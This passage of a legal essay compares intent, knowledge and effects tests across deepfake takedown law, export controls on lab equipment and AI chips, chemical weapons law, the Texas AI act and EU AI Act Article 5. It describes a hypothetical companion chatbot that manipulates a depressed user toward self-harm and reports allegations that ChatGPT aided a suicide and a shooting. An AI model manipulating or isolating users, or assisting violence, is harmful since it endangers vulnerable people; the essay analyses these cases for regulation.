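Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people would use the system to remove lawful material. Before he signed the bill, President Trump told Congress that he would use it himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". A platform risks a penalty if it leaves an unlawful picture up, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith, so smaller platforms may delete whatever anyone reports. The Act sets no specific penalty for a false notice and does not require platforms to hear from the person who posted the picture.

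A moderator can at least see whether a reported picture is intimate, so a notice against an ordinary political cartoon should fail. The short deadline is justified because a platform can restore a lawful picture after a week but cannot recall an abusive one that thousands of people have copied. That difference does not justify leaving out a right of reply or a penalty for deliberate lies, since both would protect lawful speech without delaying the first removal.

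The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* imposes a similar duty. It requires proportionate systems for taking down reported images, according to the wording in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

### Tools for undressing people

A "nudification" tool turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. One such website received 38 million visits in the first eight months of 2021, according to the Commission. Prosecuting individual users does little to stop a business of that size, so section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* targets suppliers. Since 29 June 2026, it has been an offence to make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as" a generator of fake intimate images.

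Those three words make purpose relevant again, but it is the purpose of the tool rather than the private wishes of its maker. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think someone had made or supplied the tool for that use. A website that advertises "undress anyone" is clearly covered, even if its owner claims to have built it for artists. The Texas ban on systems developed with the "sole intent" of producing unlawful deepfakes, by contrast, depends on the developer's aim.

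General image models are harder to classify. A company that offers one for advertising and illustration has not clearly supplied a nudification tool, even if some users misuse it. That might change if the company adds a "remove clothing" button, or learns that thousands of people are using the model to make nude images of strangers and does nothing. The Act does not specify how much misuse would make the company a supplier of such a tool.

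The ban covers generators of consensual and non-consensual images alike, as Hanson and Levitt (2026) explain in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*. Consent matters in the defence, which lets suppliers avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool without the consent of the person shown. This gives the supplier of a doubtful tool a good reason to install safeguards before anyone complains. Developers who release a model for people to run on their own computers may find the defence harder to prove, because they cannot supervise those users afterwards.

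### What a model can know about consent

Police can ask the woman in a picture whether she agreed to it, and a platform can act when she reports it. When an AI model is asked to make the picture, it has only the user's photograph and the user's word, so it can't verify consent any more than it can verify purpose. A man who uploads a picture of a colleague can say that she is his wife and that she asked for the image.

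Refusing everyone does much less harm here than it does for address searches, because few people need an AI model to make a realistic nude of a real person. A company can therefore ban such images altogether, even though this will disappoint a few consenting adults.

A specialist service for adult performers could check consent more thoroughly by requiring the person in the photograph to appear on camera and approve each use. This would stop a man who uploads a colleague's picture, but it would not always reveal that a violent partner off camera was forcing the person to agree. The check also fails if a user uploads no photograph and instead describes a neighbour in enough detail to produce her likeness.

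### When there is nobody to ask

Consent works for intimate images because a particular person appears in the picture and has the right to refuse. Computer hacking laws can similarly rely on authorisation because a computer usually has an owner who can allow or forbid access.

Spoofing, unlike an intimate deepfake, has no one person whose consent a rule could require. Coscia's false orders misled whoever happened to be trading, and no single trader could have consented for the whole market. Political disinformation and attacks on public infrastructure raise the same problem on a larger scale, because they may put millions of people at risk and nobody can identify them all beforehand.

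Even when a harm has an identifiable victim, a consent rule suits it only if that person should have a veto, as people should over nude pictures of themselves. Applied to a court summons, the rule would block lawful work that the courts depend on, because the woman whose address a process server needs would probably refuse to give it, and hardly any defendant agrees to be sued.

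## Export controls: what the seller knows about the buyer's plans

A company that exports laboratory equipment cannot ask a weapon's future victims for consent, and a buyer who plans to make a weapon will not admit it. Export law therefore requires the seller to get a licence once it knows enough about the buyer's plans.

Suppose a firm makes freeze dryers, which preserve frozen material by removing its water. Producers of instant coffee and vaccines use them, and someone who wanted to store bacteria for a weapon could place an order that looked the same as theirs.

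### Lists and catch-alls

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They start with a list of goods, software and technology, most of them defined by technical features. A freeze dryer is on the list if it can be sterilised with steam, gas or vapour and can collect at least 10 kg of ice in 24 hours. For AI chips, one of the measures is performance density, roughly computing power per square millimetre. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives a threshold of 5.92. A seller can check such figures without knowing anything about the buyer, although the destination also affects whether a listed item needs a licence.

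Manufacturers can design products to fall just outside a list. In October 2022 BIS set a threshold for AI chips that depended partly on how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then sold China two models with slower connections, the A800 and H800, until BIS dropped that part of the test a year later. A list also leaves out ordinary things useful to a weapons maker, such as a freeze dryer that collects only 5 kg of ice.

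A second layer of export controls, known as catch-all controls, covers unlisted goods when the exporter knows of a forbidden end use. The American ones are in Part 744 of the export regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps separate from its list-based controls. They can apply even to goods that otherwise need no licence for their destination, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance*.

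According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) overview, Part 744 covers nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, military intelligence in certain countries, and some work on supercomputers and chip manufacturing. It also restricts sales to organisations on the BIS Entity List, whatever they say they want the goods for.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* is the rule that matters most for the small freeze dryer. The firm needs a licence if it knows, at the time of export, that the item "will be used" to design, produce or stockpile such weapons anywhere in the world. None of the usual licence exceptions apply. BIS refuses the licence if the export would contribute materially to the weapons.

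The rule forbids certain uses by the buyer, but whether the seller violates it depends on what the seller knows about the buyer's plans. The Ohio firm can break the rule even if it only wants to be paid for a freeze dryer.

### What counts as knowledge

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "knowledge" to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, because sellers would hardly ever need a licence under this rule if it required certainty. Officials can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning more. NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog calls such awareness an equal alternative to actual knowledge, and distinguishes it from the wilfulness that triggers criminal liability.

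Unlike the *Model Penal Code*, the export definition of knowledge makes no exception for people who actually believe the fact is false. So if a salesman sincerely trusts a buyer that claims to be a coffee company but sells no coffee, his belief may not protect his employer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has never put a number on "high". Its *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not", judged by what a reasonable person in the seller's position would conclude. BIS thought this would change little in practice, because a company that suspects a weapons programme usually applies for a licence or gives up the sale under either wording. But the reasonable-person test would have moved the rule from what the seller realised towards what it ought to have realised, a standard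 that English harassment law also uses. The current definition still has the older wording.

The 2004 proposal also offered sellers some protection. A firm that checked its customer, resolved any warning signs and reported them to BIS before shipping would have been safe from penalties over those signs, unless it actually knew of the forbidden use or had withheld information. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. This was the better part of the proposal, because it would have given small exporters a definite way to finish their checks. BIS counted 149 businesses that applied in 2003 for licences based on knowledge, and estimated that up to 106 of them were small.

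### Red flags and the duty to ask

The seller still has to learn something about the buyer's plans. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* lists 29 red flags that should make an exporter suspicious. In one, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. In others, the customer pays cash for something expensive that buyers normally finance, turns down routine installation, or names a freight company as the final destination. Some newer flags concern chipmaking, such as an order for customised equipment from a distributor with no factory.

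Without a red flag, the Ohio firm can generally believe what the customer tells it and has no duty to investigate. If the supposed coffee company doesn't know how much a freeze dryer holds and refuses training, the firm has to ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. It can go ahead with the sale if the explanation is good; otherwise it should drop the sale or give BIS the facts, usually in a licence application. If it ships anyway, BIS may treat it as having known about the buyer's plans.

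This duty starts long before a forbidden use is probable. Suppose one buyer in 500 wants the machine for a weapon, and each red flag is ten times as common among those buyers as among honest ones. One flag raises the probability from 0.2% to about 2%. If the flags are independent, two raise it to 17% and three to 67%. Even a 2% probability is enough to justify a phone call. The buyer's answer is also evidence, because an honest coffee company can easily describe its factory.

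Firms might prefer not to know what a buyer plans to do with their product. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns them not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the end use. BIS usually treats such a policy as a reason for a heavier penalty. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge, so a firm cannot protect itself by keeping its sales staff and compliance officers apart.

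Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university that was on the Entity List and had bought through an alias. According to the Justice Department, staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was, and a sales manager had told colleagues to use the alias in English and write the university's real name only in Chinese characters. The company agreed to pay more than $140 million. Because the university was on the list, prosecutors did not need to prove what it designed with the software.

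Other evidence of knowledge is weaker. BIS accused the exporter Unisol of knowingly breaking the rules on cameras after another company sent it a warning. GW Thompson Law questioned whether an outside tip-off is enough, since the charging letter did not address whether anyone at Unisol had read the warning. An unread warning shows poor office management, but it shows awareness of a high probability only if there is some sign that staff noticed it or chose not to look.

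The red flags also work best against careless buyers. The list is public, so a patient buyer can rent a factory, put up a website and accept the seller's training to avoid raising them.

### Letters that replace the seller's judgement

The government sometimes knows more than any seller could, perhaps from spies or other companies' shipments. Section 744.4 lets BIS tell an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence because there is "an unacceptable risk" of weapons use or diversion. BIS can do this by telephone but must follow up with a signed notice within two working days. If the goods are already on their way, the exporter must stop the shipment until it has a licence.

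Once a firm receives such a letter, its own opinion of the buyer no longer matters, and BIS does not have to prove what the buyer intended. But a firm that has received no letter must still act on what it knows.

Similar powers apply to other end uses, and BIS has used these letters to control whole products. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a chip designed for China to stay within the list's limits, would need a licence because buyers might use it in a Chinese supercomputer or divert it to one. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. The letter had the same effect as adding the chip to the list, but without the published text and public comment that usually accompany a new entry. Secrecy is easier to defend when a letter concerns a single suspicious buyer, because publishing it would warn that buyer.

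### The European rule on surveillance tools

The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 has a similar catch-all in Article 4. Exporters of unlisted goods need authorisation if their national authority tells them that the goods are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported military equipment. An exporter who becomes aware of such an intended use without being told by the authority must notify it, and the authority then decides whether to require authorisation.

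Article 5 extends this approach to unlisted cyber-surveillance items, which the Regulation defines as items specially designed to covertly monitor people through data from information and telecommunications systems. The forbidden uses are internal repression and serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The duty to notify depends on what the exporter has learned from its own "due diligence findings", and a firm that investigates little will have few findings. The European Commission tried to correct this weakness in its 2024 guidelines, which call for exporters to take active steps to investigate how their items will be used. But the guidelines also interpret awareness as positive knowledge, not a mere possibility of misuse, so the European standard seems harder to meet than "high probability".

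Repression is also harder to foresee than a weapons programme. The customer is often a police force, which may use the same software to find a kidnapper and to follow a journalist. An exporter cannot predict every target, but it can check whether the force has spied on journalists before and whether a judge must approve each use. The answers are probably the best evidence available before the sale.

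The optional part of both articles would help more. It lets member states extend the duty to exporters who have only "grounds for suspecting" a forbidden use, a standard closer to the American red flags.

### How a technical definition caught the defenders

Lawmakers had already tried to control spying tools by their technical features. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agree on common export control lists, added controls related to "intrusion software". Companies such as Gamma Group and Hacking Team had been selling governments programs that secretly took over phones and computers, and some of those governments had used them against dissidents.

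The definition of intrusion software, which the Bureau of Industry and Security still uses, covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also extract or change data, or make the device run instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers and software for tracking lost equipment, among other things. The controls applied to the systems for creating, operating and delivering intrusion software and to the technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself.

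The export controls on technology for developing intrusion software also covered the work of many people who protect computers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone often writes a small program that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and sends the manufacturer an explanation of how the program works. If the manufacturer is abroad, the researcher has exported controlled technology. Defenders need to share such material within hours during an attack, but a licence can take weeks.

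When BIS proposed American rules in 2015, security companies and researchers sent hundreds of comments, most of them hostile. That year, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it was uncertain about Japan's version of the controls. BIS dropped its proposal, and American officials reopened negotiations on the text with the other members.

In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also tied the software controls more closely to the command and control of intrusion software, and excluded tools limited to delivering updates with the owner's permission. BIS put its own version into force in 2022, with a broad licence exception. An exporter cannot use that exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's authorisation.

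So the revision brought purpose and the seller's knowledge back into the rule. This works fairly well because these purposes leave evidence. A manufacturer can confirm that it received a report of a flaw, and a company under attack can confirm that it asked for help.

The controls were of some use against their intended targets. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher group, which had taken over Gamma's spyware, with selling it to Turkey without a licence.

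### Chemical weapons: purpose tied to type and quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only if the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement, including riot control.

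Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water and killed soldiers in the First World War. A list of banned chemicals would either close waterworks by including it or miss an old and simple weapon by leaving it out. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead judges chemicals by purpose and quantity, so a town may keep chlorine to treat its water. If the town stores a hundred times what the waterworks could use, an inspector can cite the excess to challenge the stated purpose. The ban also covers poisons not yet invented, because it extends beyond the Convention's lists of chemicals, which mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors may visit.

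The formula has no lower limit, a weakness the US Supreme Court faced in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her best friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She took an arsenic compound from her employer, ordered another toxic chemical online, and went to the friend's home at least 24 times to spread them on her car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend noticed the powder nearly every time, and her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water.

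Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Convention and closely copies its definition. Revenge is not a peaceful purpose, so the chemicals fit the statute's wording. She could not rely on the quantity test, because no amount of poison is consistent with a permitted purpose if the owner means to hurt someone. She received six years in prison.

All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, held that Congress had not clearly meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons crime. He pointed out that, on the government's reading, a parent who thought of poisoning the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would possess a chemical weapon. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the statute plainly covered Bond's conduct, but would have held that Congress had no power to punish it.

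Although Scalia read the words of the statute better, Roberts reached a result that is more useful to drafters. A ban defined by purpose needs a threshold of seriousness, or it will treat a jealous neighbour and an army the same way. Congress could have set one, for example by requiring a risk of mass casualties.

### Chips and the models they train

AI chips make the buyer's purpose even harder to know in advance. The same chips can train a shopping assistant in March and a model that sorts intercepted phone calls in April, and a single general-purpose model might do both jobs.

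BIS first tried to control such training by its purpose. In a policy statement of May 2025, it warned that an exporter might need a licence for advanced chips if it knew that a customer, such as a foreign cloud company, would use them to train AI models for parties based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered data centres that used chips they already had for such training, and Americans who supported it.

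Guidance issued the same day suggested red flags, such as a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run the chips it orders. Failing to show this is good evidence that the chips are going somewhere else, but it doesn't indicate what a model is for, since military and commercial training use the same electricity.

A cloud company could also truthfully say that its customers never told it what their models were for. Outside those end uses, it hardly needed to ask. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the export rules. A Chinese company that could not import the chips could therefore rent them in another country.

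The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, largely replaces the question of the buyer's purpose with one about whom the data centre serves. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The bureau says the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting around the existing limits on chip shipments (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

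Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or about 330 of the later B200s. Operators must add up the computing power of data centres they have linked to work as one.

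The rule also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after it has bought the chips. Centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days or face "future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster says some assertions in the rule about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires a licence to send the chips to any customer in five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided the exporter files reports. For direct sales to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) had already replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips. The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments and a requirement that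 buyers check their own remote customers.

| Rule | What it depends on | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 statement on training | Models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, trained for parties based in embargoed countries | Purpose and headquarters |
| November 2026 rule on remote access | More than 12 million units for companies with a headquarters or parent in Macau or an embargoed country | Quantity and ownership |
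| Exemption from the remote-access rule | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media | Use |
| November 2026 rule on five countries | Shipment to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, with an exemption for American companies | Location and ownership |
| January 2026 policy on sales to China | Shipments of no more than half the volume sold for use in the United States, and no forbidden end use or user | Quantity, purpose and identity |

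BIS justifies the remote-access rule on the grounds that large amounts of computing power could help to develop weapons or conduct cyber-espionage. But a Chinese hospital group needs a licence if it rents enough chips, even if it wants to train a model to find tumours. The rule does not cover a Swiss company with worse intentions, though the older catch-alls still do if the seller knows what the company is planning.

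This is a blunt way to sort customers, and it burdens many who have no connection with any army, but it is easier to enforce than the May 2025 statement. A data centre can measure the computing power it rents out and ask for company records, but it can't reliably learn what a model will do after training. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so the hospital group can explain and document its purpose there.

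Customers can also hide who owns them, so the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres to look for indirect control. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that chip sales to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary need a licence, just as sales to its head office do. A customer might also get around the quantity limit by renting slightly less than the threshold from each of several unconnected operators. That would suit many small jobs better than one large training run, which needs its chips close together.

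The exemption for recommender systems makes the rule depend again on how the buyer plans to use the chips. A social media company could rent thousands of chips to choose videos for its users and then use some of them for a language model. The data centre's operator could detect this only by monitoring what the customer runs, which is much more intrusive than an identity check.

### Smuggling and diversion

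Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because it serviced and supported only authorised products. The lack of support gives a large company a reason to avoid smuggled chips, but it doesn't show how many others bought them.

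In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The paperwork misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. Prosecutors said that others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Nvidia said that even second-hand sales of older products received strict scrutiny and that it would keep working with the government against smuggling.

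In a larger case, prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, in March 2026. They alleged that the group sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in South-East Asia as a way of supplying China, and set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Super Micro, which was not a defendant, said the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating.

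If the allegations are right, the inspectors checked something observable, whether the servers were there, and the sellers faked it. Counting boxes was not enough to catch this. An inspector would have needed to switch the machines on or compare their serial numbers with the sales records.

Prosecutors in both cases relied on destinations, labels and false statements, and did not have to establish what the Chinese buyers wanted the chips for. Five weeks after the announcement of Hsu's guilty plea, BIS began to consider licences for sales of the H200, one of the chip models he had smuggled, so an exporter with a licence could now lawfully send it to China.

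## Texas and the European Union: two ways to write purpose into AI law

Export rules depend on what a seller knows about its buyer. Two newer statutes regulate the companies that build and run AI systems. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, mostly forbids developing or deploying a system if the company's intent is one the Act lists. The European Union's AI Act forbids certain manipulative systems if they have either the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour, so a company can break it without intending that distortion.

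### What Texas forbids

Texas's *H.B. No. 149* applies to anyone who does business in the state, makes something its residents use, or develops or deploys AI there, but two of its bans cover only government bodies.

| Who | Forbidden use of AI | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Inciting or encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime | The person "intentionally aims" to do this |
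| Anyone | Restricting someone's rights under the US Constitution | "Sole intent" |
| Anyone | Unlawful discrimination against a protected class, such as a race or sex | Intent to discriminate |
| Anyone | Producing or distributing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes | "Sole intent" |
| Anyone | Sexual text chats in which the system poses as a child | Intentional development or distribution |
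| Government | Scoring people socially in ways that may lead to unfair treatment or violate their rights | Intent to assign such a score |
| Government | Identifying a particular person from biometric data or images gathered online, without consent and in breach of their rights | Purpose of identifying that person |

"Sole intent" is the hardest of these to prove. The owner of an app that undresses people in photographs could add an ordinary photo filter and then claim that the app has two aims. A court might accept the filter as a second aim. It should not accept wanting money as one, because that is the owner's motive, not the system's purpose. The ban on posing as a child leaves out the word "sole", and a court can apply most of it by reading the chats. The ban on restricting constitutional rights will rarely affect a private company, since most of those rights limit only governments.

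Under the act's discrimination ban, disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to show intent. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than others, whatever its aim. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 60% of applicants over 50 and 30% of equally qualified younger ones. Those figures alone would not prove a violation, but they probably would if there were also an email asking the engineers for a younger workforce.

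Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* points out that state law already prohibited intentional discrimination, so the AI law's ban on it adds little. Law360's *Unique Aspects Of Texas' Approach To AI Regulation* describes the intent standard as a break with Colorado's AI law. The standard also departs from the Texas Legislature's earlier draft, *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, which used an effects test by defining algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which a deployed system "creates" unlawful discrimination.

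### How the attorney general would prove an intent

Only the Texas attorney general can sue under the act. Once somebody complains through the office's website, the attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information. The first item the attorney general can request is a "high-level description" of the system's purpose and intended use. The company writes that description knowing it is under investigation, so it is poor evidence of what anyone intended.

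Other items on the list are more useful. The attorney general can ask how the company measures the system's performance. If the company tracks only how long people keep chatting, that is some evidence of its priorities. The attorney general can also ask for the system's "known limitations," and the answer may show what the company knew before anyone got hurt. Finally, the attorney general can demand other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation, which could include emails and test results.

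The attorney general must then give the company written notice and wait 60 days before suing. The company can avoid a lawsuit if it fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its internal policies to prevent another. Otherwise, it owes $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it could have fixed, $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it could not have fixed, and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues. The state cannot collect a penalty for a system that nobody has deployed.

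Two defences narrow the act further. A defendant is not liable if "another person" uses its system in a way the act prohibits. This protects a company when someone else turns its general model into a tool for inciting crime. A defendant is also not liable if it discovers the violation through testing, feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, or certain internal reviews. This second defence does not expressly require the defendant to fix the violation.

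That defence would make more sense in a law about effects. A company may need to test its hiring tool to learn that it disadvantages women, but it should already know what it intended. The act also presumes that defendants used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", although none of the chapter's bans requires it. Both provisions look like remnants of the earlier approach.

### How Europe added effects to purpose

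The European Commission's 2021 proposal also depended on the system's purpose. It would have banned systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to materially distort a person's behaviour" in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. The blogger Boucher quoted this wording, wondered whether anyone could enforce it, and pointed out that many existing technologies distort behaviour.

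Lawmakers then widened the ban in some respects and narrowed it in others. The European Parliament's amendments of June 2023 replaced "in order to" with "with the objective to or the effect of". According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the final text also added manipulative and deceptive techniques and covered harm to groups. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the result, Article 5(1)(a), which has four parts:

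1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

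The 2021 version did not require an impaired decision or significant harm. A prosecutor no longer has to prove what the company wanted, but has to prove more about what happened to the user. This seems a reasonable exchange, because without those two requirements a test based on effects could outlaw much ordinary advertising.

The word "purposefully" remains in the second part, and a developer could argue that it restores an intent requirement. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, apply the ban even if the distortion "occurs without the intent of the provider or deployer", as quoted in AI Law Decoded's *Prohibited AI Practices Under the EU AI Act*. Holla's *The AI Act explained*, a law firm's summary, says the ban also covers manipulation that a system picks up unintentionally from its training data. The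 guidelines do not bind judges, though, and the EU's Court of Justice could still read "purposefully" more strictly.

Under the guidelines, showing an effect requires a plausible causal link between the technique and the change in behaviour. The guidelines take the concept of material distortion from European consumer law. Whether harm is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. *Recital 29*, part of the act's introductory text, includes physical, psychological and financial harm. It also gives companies some protection, because an intention to distort behaviour may not be presumed when the cause lies outside the system and the company could not reasonably have foreseen it.

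### A companion chatbot under both laws

Suppose a company releases a companion chatbot for general conversation and trains it to keep people talking. Most users tell it about their day. But over several weeks, it agrees with a depressed man that nobody would miss him, tells him that his sister will never understand him as well as it does, and pleads with him whenever he tries to log off. He then seriously injures himself. The company's launch plan describes a product to reduce loneliness, and nobody there wanted him to come to harm.

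The Texas act probably does not cover the company. The company aimed for long conversations, and the attorney general would have to show that it aimed to encourage self-harm. The act does not define intent, but the Texas Penal Code, which a court might consult, defines it as a conscious objective or desire.

The answer may be the same even if the company had been warned. Suppose its testers reported before launch that the chatbot encouraged self-harm in one of every 200 conversations with despairing users. With enough users, the company could be practically certain that the chatbot would encourage some of them to harm themselves. Under the *Model Penal Code*, that is knowledge, not purpose. The attorney general could argue that launching anyway shows the company aimed to encourage self-harm, but the company would reply that it tolerated a side effect. It might even use the testers' report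 as a defence, because it had discovered the problem through testing.

Under Article 5, the launch plan matters much less. The man's injury is clearly significant harm, so the dispute would be over whether the technique was manipulative and what effect it had. Pleading with a lonely user not to leave and setting him against his sister are both plausibly manipulative, but sympathetic listening is not, even if he becomes attached to it. The company would also argue that he was already depressed and might have hurt himself anyway.

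A regulator could answer part of that objection with data. For example, the company might have randomly assigned one million users to the original chatbot and another million to a version without the pleading. If 150 people in the first group and 100 in the second went to hospital after harming themselves, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance. Nobody could identify which 50 people the pleading had injured, but a regulator would not need to identify them to decide whether the product is reasonably likely to cause harm. The regulator would still have to show from the conversations that the chatbot impaired users' ability to decide, and no similar experiment can reveal what a company intended.

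Changing the facts changes which law applies:

| Situation | Texas act | Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| A group builds a chatbot to talk depressed people into suicide | Covered, even if nobody follows its advice | Covered if it manipulates or deceives them |
| A campaign's chatbot openly urges people to commit a minor crime in protest | Covered by the wording, though the act may not be read to restrict free speech | Not covered, because an open argument leaves people able to decide |
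| A user arrives with a plan to kill someone, and a general chatbot answers factual questions | Probably not covered | Probably not covered, because the chatbot did not change the user's aim |

The last case is the closest to the address search for a violent former partner. Both laws mainly address how an AI system affects the people who encounter it, so neither does much about a user who already wants to harm somebody else. Article 5 does cover some people who use AI against others. Holla gives the example of a chatbot that clones the voice of a friend or relative for financial fraud.

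In the EU, Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. This ban also requires a harmful objective or effect. If the injured user were 14, a regulator could use it without proving that the system used a manipulative technique.

### Is intent the right test for a developer?

An intent test gives developers fair warning, because a company can examine its own plans before launch and know whether it is breaking the Texas act. Under an effects test, it may find out only when somebody gets hurt. This matters most for general-purpose models. Hundreds of millions of people may use one for needs as different as homework and grief, and no developer can guarantee that every conversation will go well. A company that fears liability for every bad outcome might make its model refuse to discuss suicide at all, which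 would fail people who need to talk about it.

But Article 5 does not make a company liable for every bad outcome. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* notes that the conditions in the ban on "manipulative AI" make it narrower than the phrase suggests, since the phrase alone could cover most of the consumer internet. A single conversation that goes wrong for unforeseeable reasons would not normally meet those conditions.

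An intent test also works poorly for general tools. Their developers want many things, including revenue, popularity and useful answers, and hardly any of them want users to injure themselves, so a rule against "sole intent" misses nearly every general-purpose model. A company can also easily prepare evidence of good intent. It can write a launch plan about reducing loneliness, tell staff not to speculate about risks in emails, and later give the attorney general the plan and emails that don't mention risks. People inside the company may have had different aims, and the Texas act does not explain whose count as the company's.

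Texas is right that companies should not have to fear their own test results. If every worrying report becomes evidence in court, some companies will stop testing. It would be sensible to protect companies that find a problem, but only if they promptly fix it.

For fines against companies, the European approach is better, because outsiders can examine what a chatbot did to its users. A rule based on what the company knew might be better still. It could penalise a company that learns its chatbot is encouraging self-harm and leaves it unchanged for, say, 30 days. The company would have had fair warning, and it could not use a well-written launch plan as a defence. Neither legislature chose such a rule, but Florida has come close under older law.

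### When the user commits the crime

In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly dangerous design, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant. It describes the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, whom ChatGPT allegedly told how to tie a noose, and the 2025 Florida State University shooting, which killed two people.

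The complaint alleges that Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of the shooting, asked ChatGPT how many people he would need to kill to become notorious. It also alleges that ChatGPT told him when the student union was busiest and, minutes before the attack, explained how to operate a Glock handgun. A student looking for a quiet table might ask when the union is busy, and a new gun owner might ask how the gun works. These requests are much more alarming when they come in that order after a question about notoriety.

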